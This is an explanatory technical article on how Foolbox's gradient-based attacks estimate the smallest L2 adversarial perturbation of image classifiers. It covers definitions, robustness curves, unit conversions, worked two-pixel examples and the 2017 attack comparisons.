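# Iterative gradient attacks in Foolbox and how they estimate the smallest L2 adversarial perturbation

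## What a smallest adversarial perturbation is and how an attack estimates it

Foolbox is a free Python library for measuring how easily machine-learning classifiers err. Given a trained model and a set of inputs, its attacks search for small changes to the inputs that make the model mislabel them. The smaller the change needed, the less robust the model is. Many of the attacks follow the model's gradients over several steps and measure the size of a change by its L2 norm, or Euclidean length.

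A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a label. For an image classifier, the input x is a list of N numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. The network turns these numbers into one score, called a logit, for each class. The logits are written f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on. The predicted label is the class with the highest logit. The standard softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

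To train a network, developers also need a loss, L(x, y): a single number that is large when the model does badly on an input x whose true label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. In training, the developer works out how the loss changes with each weight of the network and adjusts the weights to bring it down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and works out how the loss changes with each entry of the input. Those N derivatives form the input gradient, ∇ₓL(x, y), which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For a small change δ to the input,

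L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + δ · ∇ₓL(x, y).

One gradient computation is therefore enough to estimate the effect of any small change to x. The estimate is accurate only close to x, and much of the difference between attacks is in how they handle this limitation.

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ that makes the classifier give a wrong label. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of VGG-19, an object-recognition network that might correctly label a picture "tiger cat" and then label it "bus" after a slight and specific change to the pixel values. People often cannot see such a change. An adversarial perturbation of some size nearly always exists, since an attacker could replace the cat with a photograph of a bus, so the quantity of interest is the size of the smallest one.

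### The definition and why attacks overshoot it

The authors of the library built it around that quantity. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, define the size of the minimum adversarial perturbation for an input x as

ρ(x) = min over δ of d(x, x + δ), subject to x + δ being adversarial,

where d is some measure of distance. The robustness R of a model is then the average of ρ(x) over many inputs, a definition they trace to work by Christian Szegedy and colleagues in 2013. With the L2 norm as the distance, d(x, x + δ) is ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_N²), and ρ(x) has a simple geometric meaning. The inputs at which the label changes form a surface, the decision boundary, and ρ(x) is the distance from x to the nearest point of that surface.

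The user chooses what counts as adversarial. By default any wrong label counts, but the user can instead require a particular wrong label, or require that the true class fall outside the model's top five. These stricter criteria can only raise ρ(x), because every input that meets them is also misclassified, so the minimum is taken over a smaller set.

Computing ρ(x) for a large network is usually infeasible. Rauber and colleagues call finding the global minimum "close to impossible in any practical setting", so they rely on attacks, which are heuristics and can overestimate ρ(x). Suppose a classifier of two-pixel images changes its label once the first pixel exceeds 0.8, and both pixels of an image are at 0.5. The shortest way across the boundary is to raise the first pixel alone by 0.3, so ρ(x) = 0.3. An attack that raises both pixels equally crosses the boundary near (0.8, 0.8), at a distance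 of √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42. That result alone shows that ρ(x) is at most about 0.42, but not whether a better attack could find a smaller perturbation, or how much smaller it could be.

An attack never underestimates the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, because any adversarial perturbation it finds is at least that large. Each success therefore gives an upper bound on ρ(x), and the average of these bounds is an upper bound on R. A failed attack gives no bound. This makes defences hard to evaluate, because a weak attack returns large distances or none, and so would an attack on a robust model.

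Rauber and colleagues recommend running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest perturbation that any of them finds. An extra attack takes computing time but can never make the estimate worse, since the minimum of several upper bounds is still an upper bound.

How much this matters became clear a year later, when Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, ran a large set of attacks from Foolbox 1.3 on classifiers of handwritten digits. One of the classifiers was a network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had hardened by training it on attacked images. Going by the Basic Iterative Method, an iterative gradient attack, the typical digit needed an L2 perturbation of 4.8 to fool this network, against 1.1 for an ordinary undefended one. The hardened network looked more than four times as robust. The fast gradient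 method, which takes a single step, failed on more than half the digits. But the Boundary Attack, which wanders along the decision boundary using only the model's labels and no gradients, brought the figure for the hardened network down to 1.4. Most of the apparent advantage had come from the attacks. (Madry's team had trained against a different measure of size, the largest change to any one pixel, so weak L2 robustness does not contradict their main claim.)

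Schott and colleagues took the best result across all attacks for each image, which is a stronger procedure than using the best single attack for every image. On the undefended network, the most successful single attack left 13% of digits correctly classified at a budget of 1.5, while combining all the attacks image by image left 8%. The combination is stronger because different attacks do best on different inputs.

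The number of attacks can be misleading, though. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* that most published attacks are small variations on one technique and make similar assumptions, so they tend to fail together. Running ten attacks that follow the same gradient may add little to running one. If a model's gradients give an attack no useful direction (gradient masking), adding one attack that works differently helps more than adding nine similar ones.

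### Two ways to pose the problem

To turn the definition into something that a computer can optimise, one needs a number that shows whether the label is wrong. Pintor and colleagues use the gap between the true class's logit and the highest of the others:

m(x) = f_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of f_j(x).

This margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. The search for the smallest perturbation is then the minimum-norm problem:

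minimise ‖δ‖₂ over δ, subject to m(x + δ) < 0 and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^N.

The last condition keeps the result a valid image, with no pixel darker than black or brighter than white.

Many attacks solve a different problem. They take a budget ε, the largest perturbation size allowed, and look for the worst error within it. This is the fixed-budget problem:

minimise m(x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^N.

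Many fixed-budget attacks raise the cross-entropy loss instead of lowering the margin as this formula does, but the aim is the same. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) treats the two problems as different ways to settle a trade-off between making the model's error confident and keeping the perturbation small. A fixed-budget attack limits the perturbation's size and tries to make the error as confident as possible within that limit, while a minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes any error at all.

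With perfect optimisation, solving either problem would solve the other. For any positive budget ε, the fixed-budget problem has a solution with a negative margin exactly when ρ(x) is smaller than ε, so one could find ρ(x) by trying budgets until failure turns to success. Real attacks do not optimise perfectly, because the margin of a neural network is not a convex function of the input and a search that moves downhill can settle in a local optimum. In the minimum-norm problem, the attack can then stop at a boundary point that is not the nearest one. In the fixed-budget problem, it can report that no error exists within the budget when one does. In the two-pixel classifier, for example, an attack with a budget of 0.35 that raises both pixels equally gets only as far as (0.75, 0.75) and fails, although a perturbation of just over 0.3 would have worked.

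### From distances to a curve

Running a minimum-norm attack on a test set gives one distance, d_x, for each input x. Foolbox's *FAQ*, written for older versions of the library, defines d_x as 0 if the model already misclassifies the unperturbed input and as infinity if the attack fails.

R is defined as an average, so a single failed attack, recorded as an infinite distance, makes it infinite. Schott and colleagues therefore report the median distance, the perturbation size at or below which the attack succeeds on half the inputs. A few extreme values barely change the median, and it stays finite as long as the attack succeeds on more than half the test set. The example code in *Python toolbox to create adversarial examples that fool neural networks*, which introduces Foolbox 2.0, also prints the median distance, along with the minimum and maximum, and counts the zeros and infinities separately.

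The distances also give the accuracy of the model under attack at any budget. Following Cinà and colleagues, the success rate of an attack at budget ε is the share of inputs with d_x ≤ ε, and robust accuracy is what remains:

robust accuracy(ε) = 1 − (number of inputs with d_x ≤ ε) / (number of inputs).

Suppose an attack on five images returns the distances 0, 0.3, 0.6, 1.1 and infinity. The median distance is 0.6. With no perturbation the model classifies four of the five images correctly, so robust accuracy at ε = 0, which is the ordinary accuracy, is 80%. It falls to 60% at ε = 0.5, 40% at ε = 1 and 20% at ε = 2. Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives a staircase that goes down by one step per image. With a thousand images the staircase looks like a smooth curve.

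One run of a minimum-norm attack gives every point on this curve, because changing the budget only changes which distances are counted. Pintor and colleagues give this as the reason for preferring such attacks for evaluating a model. A fixed-budget attack at ε = 0.5 gives only one point. Its successes carry over to larger budgets, but its failures do not. Its perturbations may also be far larger than necessary, because it seeks a confident misclassification rather than a small perturbation. Drawing the curve with a fixed-budget attack therefore requires a separate run for each budget.

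The choice of budget can also change which of two models ranks higher. Schott and colleagues compared the hardened network with their own model, measuring each perturbation by its largest change to any one pixel. At a budget of 0.3, which Madry's team had used in training, the hardened network kept 88% accuracy and the other model 77%. At 0.35, the other model would have been well ahead. It also had the higher median perturbation, 0.44 compared with 0.34 for the hardened network.

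The median also has a limitation, as Cinà and colleagues note, because it does not reflect what happens at larger budgets. In the five-image example, the curve levels off at 20% and stays there however large the budget grows. No real classifier is that robust, since a large enough budget lets an attacker replace the image with a picture of something else. A plateau therefore suggests that the attack is faulty or does not work on that model, but the median of 0.6 does not show that there is a plateau.

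If each d_x is at least as large as ρ(x), the measured robust accuracy is at least as high as the true one at every budget, and a better attack can only lower the measured curve.

### The library

In 2017, the advice to use many attacks was hard to follow because code for most attacks was either missing or tied to one deep-learning framework, and implementations of the same attack differed in their details. Rauber and colleagues, then working in Tübingen, Germany, built Foolbox to address these problems. They put its code on GitHub in June 2017 and presented Foolbox, which then included more than fifteen attacks, at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning in Sydney that year.

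Foolbox's design follows from the definition of ρ(x). A wrapper around the model gives every attack the same access to predictions and gradients, whatever framework the model comes from. A criterion defines what counts as adversarial, a distance measures the size of a perturbation, and the attack searches for the smallest perturbation that meets the criterion. An object records the smallest one found so far, along with the model, criterion and distance used. Users can change the model, criterion, distance or attack separately. One wrapper combines the predictions of one model with the gradients of another, so that gradient-based attacks can run on a model that has no gradients.

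By 2020 the library's main weakness was speed. Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) rewrote every attack from scratch for version 3, which they describe in *Foolbox Native*. The new code runs directly in the PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX frameworks and processes many inputs at once. It also lets users pass a list of budgets to an attack. Foolbox's current documentation lists more than forty attacks, counting variants for different norms.

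Development has since almost stopped. The latest release, 3.3.4, dates from March 2024. Foolbox's page on the Python Package Index lists PyTorch 1.10.1 and TensorFlow 2.6.3 as the versions used for testing, both several years old, though the maintainers expect newer ones to work. In June 2026 Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects statistics on open-source software, still listed 3.3.4 as the newest release and counted no commits, new issues or pull requests over the preceding year. It also counted about 13,800 downloads in a month, so people still use the library, but they have to add any attack published since the last release themselves.

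The Foolbox version matters when reading older results. Release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native* list fixes to several of the stronger attacks, including one in version 3.3.3 for an attack that was supposed to use the Adam optimiser but did not. Such a bug can weaken an attack and make the model look more robust than it is. Rauber and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in 2017, when they asked users to report the version along with the inputs, the attacks, any changed settings, the criterion and the distance. They also warned that only results from the same major and minor version are comparable.

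### Converting the old units

The distance is the item on that list most likely to trip up a reader. Early versions of Foolbox do not report the L2 norm. According to Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, the documentation for version 2.3, the default is the mean squared distance,

MSD(x, x′) = (1/N) · Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

and the library first divides each entry by the range of allowed values, so that an image with pixels from 0 to 255 gives the same result as one with pixels from 0 to 1. The sum in this formula is the square of the L2 norm, and so

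‖x − x′‖₂ = √(N · MSD).

Images in CIFAR-10, a standard photograph dataset, have 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so N = 3072. A reported value of 0.00001 therefore corresponds to an L2 distance of √0.03072 ≈ 0.175. A perturbation of this size, spread evenly over the image, changes each entry by about 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

The L2 distance that corresponds to this 0.00001 depends on the size of the image. It is 0.09 for a handwritten digit of 28 × 28 grey pixels and 1.23 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels.

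Squaring also exaggerates the differences between attacks. For a CIFAR-10 network, Brendel and colleagues report medians of 0.000025 for the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack, and 0.0000058 for DeepFool, an iterative one. The first is more than four times the second, but the corresponding L2 distances, 0.28 and 0.13, differ by a factor of about two.

The choice of unit does not affect which perturbation is smallest for a given image, because taking the square root preserves the order of the values. For the same reason, one can convert a median directly, as above. This does not work for a mean, because the square root of a mean is generally larger than the mean of the square roots. Without the distance for each input, one can get only an upper limit on the mean L2 distance from the mean of the old values.

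## One gradient step against many: Foolbox's first gradient attacks

Foolbox's first release included two attacks that differ only in how often they compute the input gradient. GradientAttack computes it once and searches along that direction, while IterativeGradientAttack takes several steps and recomputes it after each. Both are weak by later standards, but comparing them shows how much recomputing the gradient helps and what else an attack needs to come close to the smallest perturbation.

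### GradientAttack: one direction, many lengths

At the original input x₀, with true label y, GradientAttack computes g = ∇ₓL(x₀, y). As Rauber and colleagues describe it, the attack then looks for the smallest ε for which

x₀ + εg

is adversarial. Here ε is a multiplier that sets the length of the step, and not a budget that the user chooses.

According to Foolbox's documentation, the attack by default tries 1000 values of ε up to a maximum of 1. It tries them in increasing order and stops as soon as the model gives a wrong label. The gradient stays the same throughout, so the attack needs one gradient computation and at most 1000 predictions. Users can pass their own list of values for a finer or wider search.

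A binary search could find one of 1000 ε values in about ten predictions, but it assumes that once the label has changed, it stays changed at all larger values. A straight line through the input space can enter a region with a wrong label, leave it and later enter another, so a binary search may return the more distant crossing. Increasing ε in small steps finds the nearest crossing on the line, unless the region is so thin that a step jumps over it. The true crossing lies between the last ε that failed and the first that worked, so the spacing of the values limits the precision of the result.

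The formula above does not divide g by its length before multiplying it by ε, and the documentation does not specify whether Foolbox does. Foolbox's FAQ states only that the library multiplies gradients by the width of the input range, so that ε = 0.1 means a change of 10% of that range, whether pixel values go up to 1 or to 255. This meaning of ε holds exactly for an attack that uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, but it holds for the plain gradient only if the library first scales g so that a typical entry has size 1.

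Scaling g does not change its direction, so for GradientAttack it affects only which step lengths the attack tries, but these can still determine whether the attack succeeds. When a model is very confident in the right label, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is close to zero, and even a step of ε = 1 times the unscaled gradient might leave the input far from the boundary.

If a step takes a pixel below 0 or above 1, the attack has to clip it back into range. Rauber and Bethge (2020) point out in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* that this interferes with rescaling a perturbation to a desired length. Suppose a two-pixel image is at (0.5, 0.9) and an attack takes a step of length 0.5 in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The step leads to (0.8, 1.3), which is clipped to (0.8, 1.0). The perturbation is now only 0.32 long and points in a different direction. An attack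 that measures the distance after clipping still reports a valid upper bound on ρ(x), but an attack meant to test a budget of 0.5 has tested a much smaller one.

Two other attacks in the 2017 Foolbox library, built on the general-purpose optimisers L-BFGS and SLSQP, needed a specific wrong class to aim for. If the user didn't name one, the attacks used the class that GradientAttack had reached.

Foolbox 2.3 still included GradientAttack, but the current documentation lists neither it nor IterativeGradientAttack. The closest equivalent to GradientAttack is now L2FastGradientAttack, an implementation of the fast gradient method. It is a fixed-budget attack that takes a single gradient step within an L2 budget supplied by the user. Its only setting is a random starting point within the budget, which is off by default. GradientAttack searched over step lengths automatically, but L2FastGradientAttack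 leaves that search to the user.

### Why the plain gradient suits the L2 norm

For a small change δ, the loss rises by about δ · g. Among all changes of L2 length ε, the best one for the attacker is the one that makes this product largest. The product equals

δ · g = ‖δ‖₂ ‖g‖₂ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between δ and g. With both lengths fixed, only the angle is left to choose, and the product is largest when θ = 0. The best step is therefore δ = ε g/‖g‖₂, which points along the gradient and raises the linearised loss by ε‖g‖₂.

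The best step is different for the L-infinity norm, which measures a perturbation by its largest change to any one entry. Each entry can then change by up to ε independently of the others. Entry i contributes δᵢgᵢ to the product, and this contribution is largest when δᵢ is ε for positive gᵢ and −ε for negative gᵢ. The best step is therefore ε sign(g), which is the step the fast gradient sign method takes. It raises the linearised loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |g_N|).

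A sign step moves every entry with a nonzero gradient by ε, however small that gradient is. If all N entries move, the step's L2 length is √(N ε²) = ε√N. A CIFAR-10 image has N = 3072, so a change of 0.01 per entry gives an L2 length of 0.55.

The two steps can be compared at equal L2 length. Per unit of length, the gradient step raises the linearised loss by ‖g‖₂ and the sign step by (|g₁| + … + |g_N|)/√N, which is never larger. To produce the same rise, a sign step must therefore be longer by the factor

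√N ‖g‖₂ / (|g₁| + … + |g_N|).

If all entries of g have the same absolute size, the factor is 1. If they follow a normal distribution around zero, it is √(π/2), or about 1.25. If a tenth of the entries have the same absolute size and the rest are nearly zero, it is about √10 ≈ 3.2, because most of the sign step's length comes from pixels that hardly affect the loss.

IRT SystemX's *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.utils* applies the same reasoning in a function from CleverHans, an attack library older than Foolbox. The function takes a gradient and a norm and returns the best step. For L-infinity it returns the signs of the gradient, and for L2 it returns the gradient divided by its length. For the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes, it puts the whole step on the entry with the largest gradient, or splits it evenly among tied entries. To avoid dividing by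 zero, the L2 branch divides by one millionth whenever the gradient is shorter than that. If a very confident model's gradient is a hundred times shorter than this minimum, the step is only 1% of its intended length.

### When one step is exact

For a linear classifier with two classes, a single gradient direction leads to the true minimum. In that case the margin m(x), the true class's logit minus the other one, has the form w · x + b, and the decision boundary is the flat surface where it equals zero. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m(x))), and its gradient is

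∇ₓL = −(1 − p) w,

where p is the probability that the model gives to the true class. The factor 1 − p is what makes the gradient so small for a confident model. It changes only the length, though. The direction is always −w, which is perpendicular to the boundary.

Moving from x₀ in this direction reduces the margin by ‖w‖₂ per unit of distance, so the input reaches the boundary after a distance of m(x₀)/‖w‖₂. No shorter perturbation can reach the boundary, because δ must satisfy w · δ ≤ −m(x₀) to bring the margin down to zero, and w · δ is always at least −‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂. GradientAttack therefore finds ρ(x₀), up to the spacing of its ε values, as long as no pixel reaches the limit of its range on the way.

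A third class is enough to break this, even if everything stays linear. With several classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇ₓL = Σ over j ≠ y of pⱼ (∇fⱼ − ∇f_y).

The gradient is a sum with one term for each wrong class. Each term points towards that class's boundary and is weighted by the class's probability pⱼ. Suppose an image has two pixels, both at 0. The true class has logit 0 everywhere, and two wrong classes have logits x₁ − 0.5 and x₂ − 0.5. Raising either pixel to 0.5 reaches a boundary, so the smallest adversarial perturbation has an L2 norm of 0.5. The wrong classes are equally probable at the start, so the gradient points along the diagonal, and the attack reaches the boundary at (0.5, 0.5), a distance of 0.71. Recomputing the gradient does not help, because the two classes remain equally probable along the diagonal. DeepFool avoids this error by estimating the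 distance to each class's boundary separately.

### A curved boundary, worked through

Curvature is the problem that recomputing the gradient is meant to solve. Take another image of two black pixels, x₀ = (0, 0), and a two-class model that gives the wrong label once

s(x) = x₁ + 0.5x₂ + x₂²

reaches 1. The squared term makes the boundary a curve. The gradient of s is (1, 0.5 + 2x₂), so the second pixel matters more the brighter it gets. The loss rises whenever s does, and its gradient points the same way, so for simplicity the attacks below use the gradient of s without rescaling it.

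The gradient at the start is (1, 0.5). Moving by ε times this gradient gives s = 1.25ε + 0.25ε², which reaches 1 at ε = 0.7016. GradientAttack tries ε in steps of 0.001 and first succeeds at 0.702. The perturbation is (0.702, 0.351), with length 0.785.

The smallest adversarial perturbation is about (0.352, 0.593), with an L2 norm of 0.690. It changes the second pixel more than the first, although the gradient at the starting point favors the first. The perturbation along that single gradient direction is about 14% longer than the minimum because the starting gradient doesn't reflect how the second pixel's effect grows as it brightens.

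The sign attack does better in this example. It moves both pixels equally and reaches the boundary at (0.5, 0.5), with a perturbation of L2 length 0.707. The plain gradient is the best L2 direction for the linearised loss, but it is not always the direction of the shortest route to a curved boundary. Here the sign direction happens to be closer to it.

IterativeGradientAttack replaces the single step with a sequence:

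xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + ε g(xₖ),

where g(xₖ) is the gradient at the current point. With ε = 0.1 it proceeds as follows.

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | s | L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.128 | 0.112 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.110 | 0.267 | 0.228 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.182 | 0.424 | 0.351 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.268 | 0.606 | 0.482 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.372 | 0.824 | 0.623 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.496 | 1.095 | 0.779 |

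The path bends towards the second pixel, as it should. The attack first succeeds at step 6, at about (0.6, 0.50), with a perturbation of length 0.78. Using six gradients instead of one has shortened the perturbation by less than 1%.

Most of the remaining excess is overshoot. The sixth step takes s from 0.824 to 1.095, well past the boundary. It crosses the boundary at a length of about 0.726. Smaller steps overshoot less and follow the curve more closely. With infinitely small steps, the path is a smooth curve that meets the boundary at (0.534, 0.477), a length of 0.716.

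### Tuning the step size

Foolbox deals with the overshoot by trying many step sizes. According to its documentation, IterativeGradientAttack by default tries 100 values of ε up to 1 and takes ten steps for each. A full search therefore computes up to 1000 gradients, compared with one for GradientAttack.

In the example, suppose that ε rises in steps of 0.01. Values up to 0.05 are too small, because ten steps do not reach the boundary. At 0.06 the tenth step succeeds, but it overshoots and the perturbation is 0.798 long, which is worse than the 0.785 from a single direction. At 0.07 the eighth step lands almost exactly on the boundary, at a length of 0.727. An attack that stopped at the first ε that worked would miss this, so the search has to continue and keep the shortest success. (For a single direction, stopping early is safe, because a larger ε always means a longer perturbation, at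 least until pixels start to clip.)

A finer search can get closer to the boundary. With ε at about 0.0553, the tenth step lands on it at a length of 0.722. The attack still cannot reach 0.690, even with infinitely small steps.

This happens because the update rule is designed only to raise the loss and has no way to reduce earlier changes that turn out to add more length than necessary. Near the start, the gradient is larger for the first pixel, so that pixel changes most. By the time changing the second pixel would raise the loss more, the first has already moved a long way. The first component of the gradient is always positive in this example, so x₁ can only increase. It ends at 0.534 on the smooth path, although the best perturbation needs only 0.352.

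The smooth path ends at (0.534, 0.477), where the line back to x₀ is about 14 degrees off perpendicular to the boundary. At the nearest point of a smooth boundary, that line must be perpendicular, since otherwise moving along the boundary would bring the point closer to x₀. A shorter perturbation therefore exists nearby. To find it, the attack would have to lower x₁ and raise x₂ while staying on the boundary, and following the loss gradient does not do that. More steps of the same kind only move the input deeper into the region with the wrong label.

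To correct this, an iterative gradient attack needs a way to pull the input back towards x₀. It can limit the length of the perturbation and project back whenever a step exceeds the limit, or it can add the length to the quantity it minimises. Several attacks that Foolbox added later do one or the other. DeepFool does neither, though it often finds small perturbations.

### The comparison of 2017

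Real networks have no formula for the boundary, so researchers compare attacks by the distances they find. Foolbox's developers first published a comparison that included ordinary-sized photographs in the paper that introduced the Boundary Attack. Brendel and colleagues compared it with three gradient-based attacks on five undefended networks. These were the fast gradient sign method; DeepFool, which repeatedly steps to a linear estimate of the boundary; and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses an optimiser to balance keeping the perturbation small against causing misclassification.

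For MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, they used convolutional networks that Carlini and Wagner had used, with 1000 random validation images from each dataset. For ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1000 categories, they used 250 images and three standard pretrained networks. They ran the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool from Foolbox 0.10.0, and the Carlini–Wagner attack from Carlini and Wagner's own code with the default settings. They counted an attack as successful if the network gave any wrong label.

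The table gives the median over images of the squared L2 length divided by N, so smaller numbers mean a better attack.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, VGG-19 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 4.2 × 10⁻² | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| DeepFool | 4.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
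| Carlini–Wagner | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

The single-step attack came last on every network. On MNIST, its median L2 distance was 5.7, compared with 1.8 for DeepFool and 1.3 for Carlini–Wagner. On the other networks, its distances were two to just over four times DeepFool's.

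The ranking of the iterative attacks varied between networks. Carlini–Wagner found the smallest perturbations on MNIST, but DeepFool found smaller ones than Carlini–Wagner on the other four networks. The Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients, was narrowly the best on CIFAR-10. A more elaborate attack with its default settings can evidently do worse than a simpler one.

How much of the single-step attack's deficit comes from taking only one step is hard to tell from this table. For one thing, the attack was probably solving a different problem. A sign step is the best choice for L-infinity, and the table measures L2. (The name in the paper includes the word "sign", but the formula given there adds the gradient itself, so even this is not certain.)

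The ImageNet figures also look like an artefact of the search. If Foolbox 0.10.0 tried the same 1000 values of ε as later versions, the smallest was 0.001. A sign step of that size changes every entry by 0.001, which gives a score of exactly 0.001² = 10⁻⁶, the value in the table for VGG-19 and ResNet-50. Clipping of very dark or bright pixels could explain the slightly lower figure for Inception-v3. It seems that the first step already fooled the network for at least half of the images, and that the attack could not try a smaller one. The developers later fixed this in version 0.12.4, which improved GradientAttack and the sign attack "to handle smaller epsilons", according to the release notes reproduced by Ecosyste.ms.

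The CIFAR-10 score has a milder form of the same problem. It corresponds to ε = 0.005, the fifth value on the list, so for an image with that result the true crossing lay between 0.004 and 0.005, and the attack may have overstated the distance by up to a quarter. If the gradient's entries are roughly normally distributed, using only their signs adds about another 25% to the distance. Together these two effects could account for a factor of almost 1.6, out of a total gap to DeepFool of about 2.1.

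On MNIST the spacing hardly matters, since the score corresponds to a step of about 0.2, which is about two hundred values up the list. The gap is also larger there, so the MNIST result is the best evidence in the table that a single step does badly. The choice of norm may still explain part of the gap, because digits have large black backgrounds and much of a sign step's length can go to pixels that have little effect.

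The researchers also counted how much computation each attack needed, averaged over 20 images on ResNet-50. DeepFool used about 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations. Carlini–Wagner used 16,000 of each, and the Boundary Attack used 1.2 million predictions and no gradients. DeepFool's total is far below both the 1000 predictions that GradientAttack may make along its one direction and the 1000 gradients of a full IterativeGradientAttack search. An attack can therefore recompute the gradient repeatedly and still need little computation, if it uses each gradient efficiently.

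In a second experiment, the attacks had to produce a particular wrong label, which was the next class in the list for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and a random class for ImageNet. Brendel and colleagues ran only Carlini–Wagner and the Boundary Attack. The median L2 distance for Carlini–Wagner rose from 1.3 to 1.9 on MNIST, doubled from 0.15 to 0.30 on CIFAR-10, and roughly tripled on VGG-19. Carlini–Wagner did better than the Boundary Attack on all three networks, but had done so only on MNIST when any wrong label was allowed. So the ranking of attacks can depend on the criterion as well as the network.

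These results are all from 2017, when Foolbox and most of its attacks were new. They do not include IterativeGradientAttack, so they do not directly measure how much Foolbox's iterative attack improved on its single-step version.

In the notes for version 1.2.0, from mid-2018, the developers announced a rebuilt Basic Iterative Method with versions for the L-infinity, L1 and L2 norms, and recommended it "instead of IterativeGradientAttack and IterativeGradientSignAttack". They gave no reason, but the rebuilt attack limits the size of the perturbation and adjusts that limit as it searches, while IterativeGradientAttack had no such limit.

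## Projected gradient steps with a search for the smallest budget

IterativeGradientAttack cannot undo its early changes. The Basic Iterative Method, which replaced it in Foolbox, and the closely related projected gradient descent fix this by keeping the perturbation inside a ball of radius ε around the original input. Once the perturbation reaches the edge of the ball, increasing the change to one pixel requires reducing the change to others. Both attacks use a fixed budget ε, so estimating the smallest perturbation also requires searching over ε. Foolbox 1 and 2 ran that search automatically, but users of Foolbox 3 have to run it themselves.

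### What happens in each iteration

Let δ be the current perturbation and g = ∇ₓL(x₀ + δ, y) the gradient at the current input. The attack first takes a step of fixed length α along the gradient:

u = δ + α g/‖g‖₂.

If u is now longer than ε, the attack projects it back onto the ball:

v = u · min(1, ε/‖u‖₂).

Finally it clips every pixel to the valid range, which gives the new perturbation:

δ ← clip(x₀ + v, 0, 1) − x₀.

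The first operation divides the gradient by its length, so the attack does not slow down when a confident model produces a tiny gradient. Without this normalisation, a step size that works for one model may be far too small for another. Not every implementation normalises the gradient. In a discussion on GitHub, one user could find no normalisation in a library's projected gradient descent, although Madry's team had used it. Another participant replied that the plain gradient follows the strict definition of the method.

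The nearest point of the ball to an outside point lies on the straight line to the centre, so the projection shrinks the perturbation u without changing its direction. The file *distances.py* on GitHub, which uses the same array library as Foolbox 3, computes the scaling factor ε/‖u‖₂, where ε is the ball's radius, and caps it at 1 so that a perturbation already inside the ball keeps its length.

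Clipping never increases the change to a pixel, because the original value was valid. A perturbation that fits the budget before clipping therefore still fits it afterwards.

Some versions start at a random point in the ball instead of x₀. This can help when the gradient at x₀ is misleading, and it makes repeated runs follow different paths. Foolbox's documentation describes the Basic Iterative Method as projected gradient descent without the random start. The release that rebuilt the Basic Iterative Method also added projected gradient descent with and without a random start, according to release notes on PyUp, a service that tracks Python packages.

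Libraries can choose the random starting point in different ways. Torchattacks, an attack library for PyTorch, draws a random direction and then a length between 0 and ε, so the average start is halfway to the edge of the ε-ball. A point drawn uniformly from the whole ball is nearly always close to the edge if the image has many pixels. This is because the fraction of the ball's volume within 99% of its radius is 0.99ᴺ, where N is the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image, that fraction is less than 10⁻¹³.

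### Sliding along the edge of the ball

The projection helps in the two-pixel example with the curved boundary, where the label changes once the score s reaches 1. The smallest perturbation that changes the label has length 0.690, and IterativeGradientAttack could not get below 0.716 even with infinitely small steps. With a budget of ε = 0.70 and ten steps of length 0.2ε = 0.14, the Basic Iterative Method reaches the edge of the ball at the sixth step.

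| Step | x₁ | x₂ | s | L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.549 | 0.424 | 0.940 | 0.693 |
| 6 | 0.534 | 0.453 | 0.965 | 0.700 |
| 7 | 0.515 | 0.474 | 0.977 | 0.700 |
| 8 | 0.497 | 0.493 | 0.987 | 0.700 |
| 9 | 0.481 | 0.509 | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| 10 | 0.466 | 0.523 | 1.0002 | 0.700 |

From the sixth step on, x₁ falls while x₂ rises. Each gradient step still raises both pixels, but the projection then shrinks both by the same factor, and the first pixel loses more than it gained. The perturbation moves along the edge of the ball towards the point with the highest score. It would stop there, because the gradient at that point is parallel to the perturbation, so the projection exactly cancels each step.

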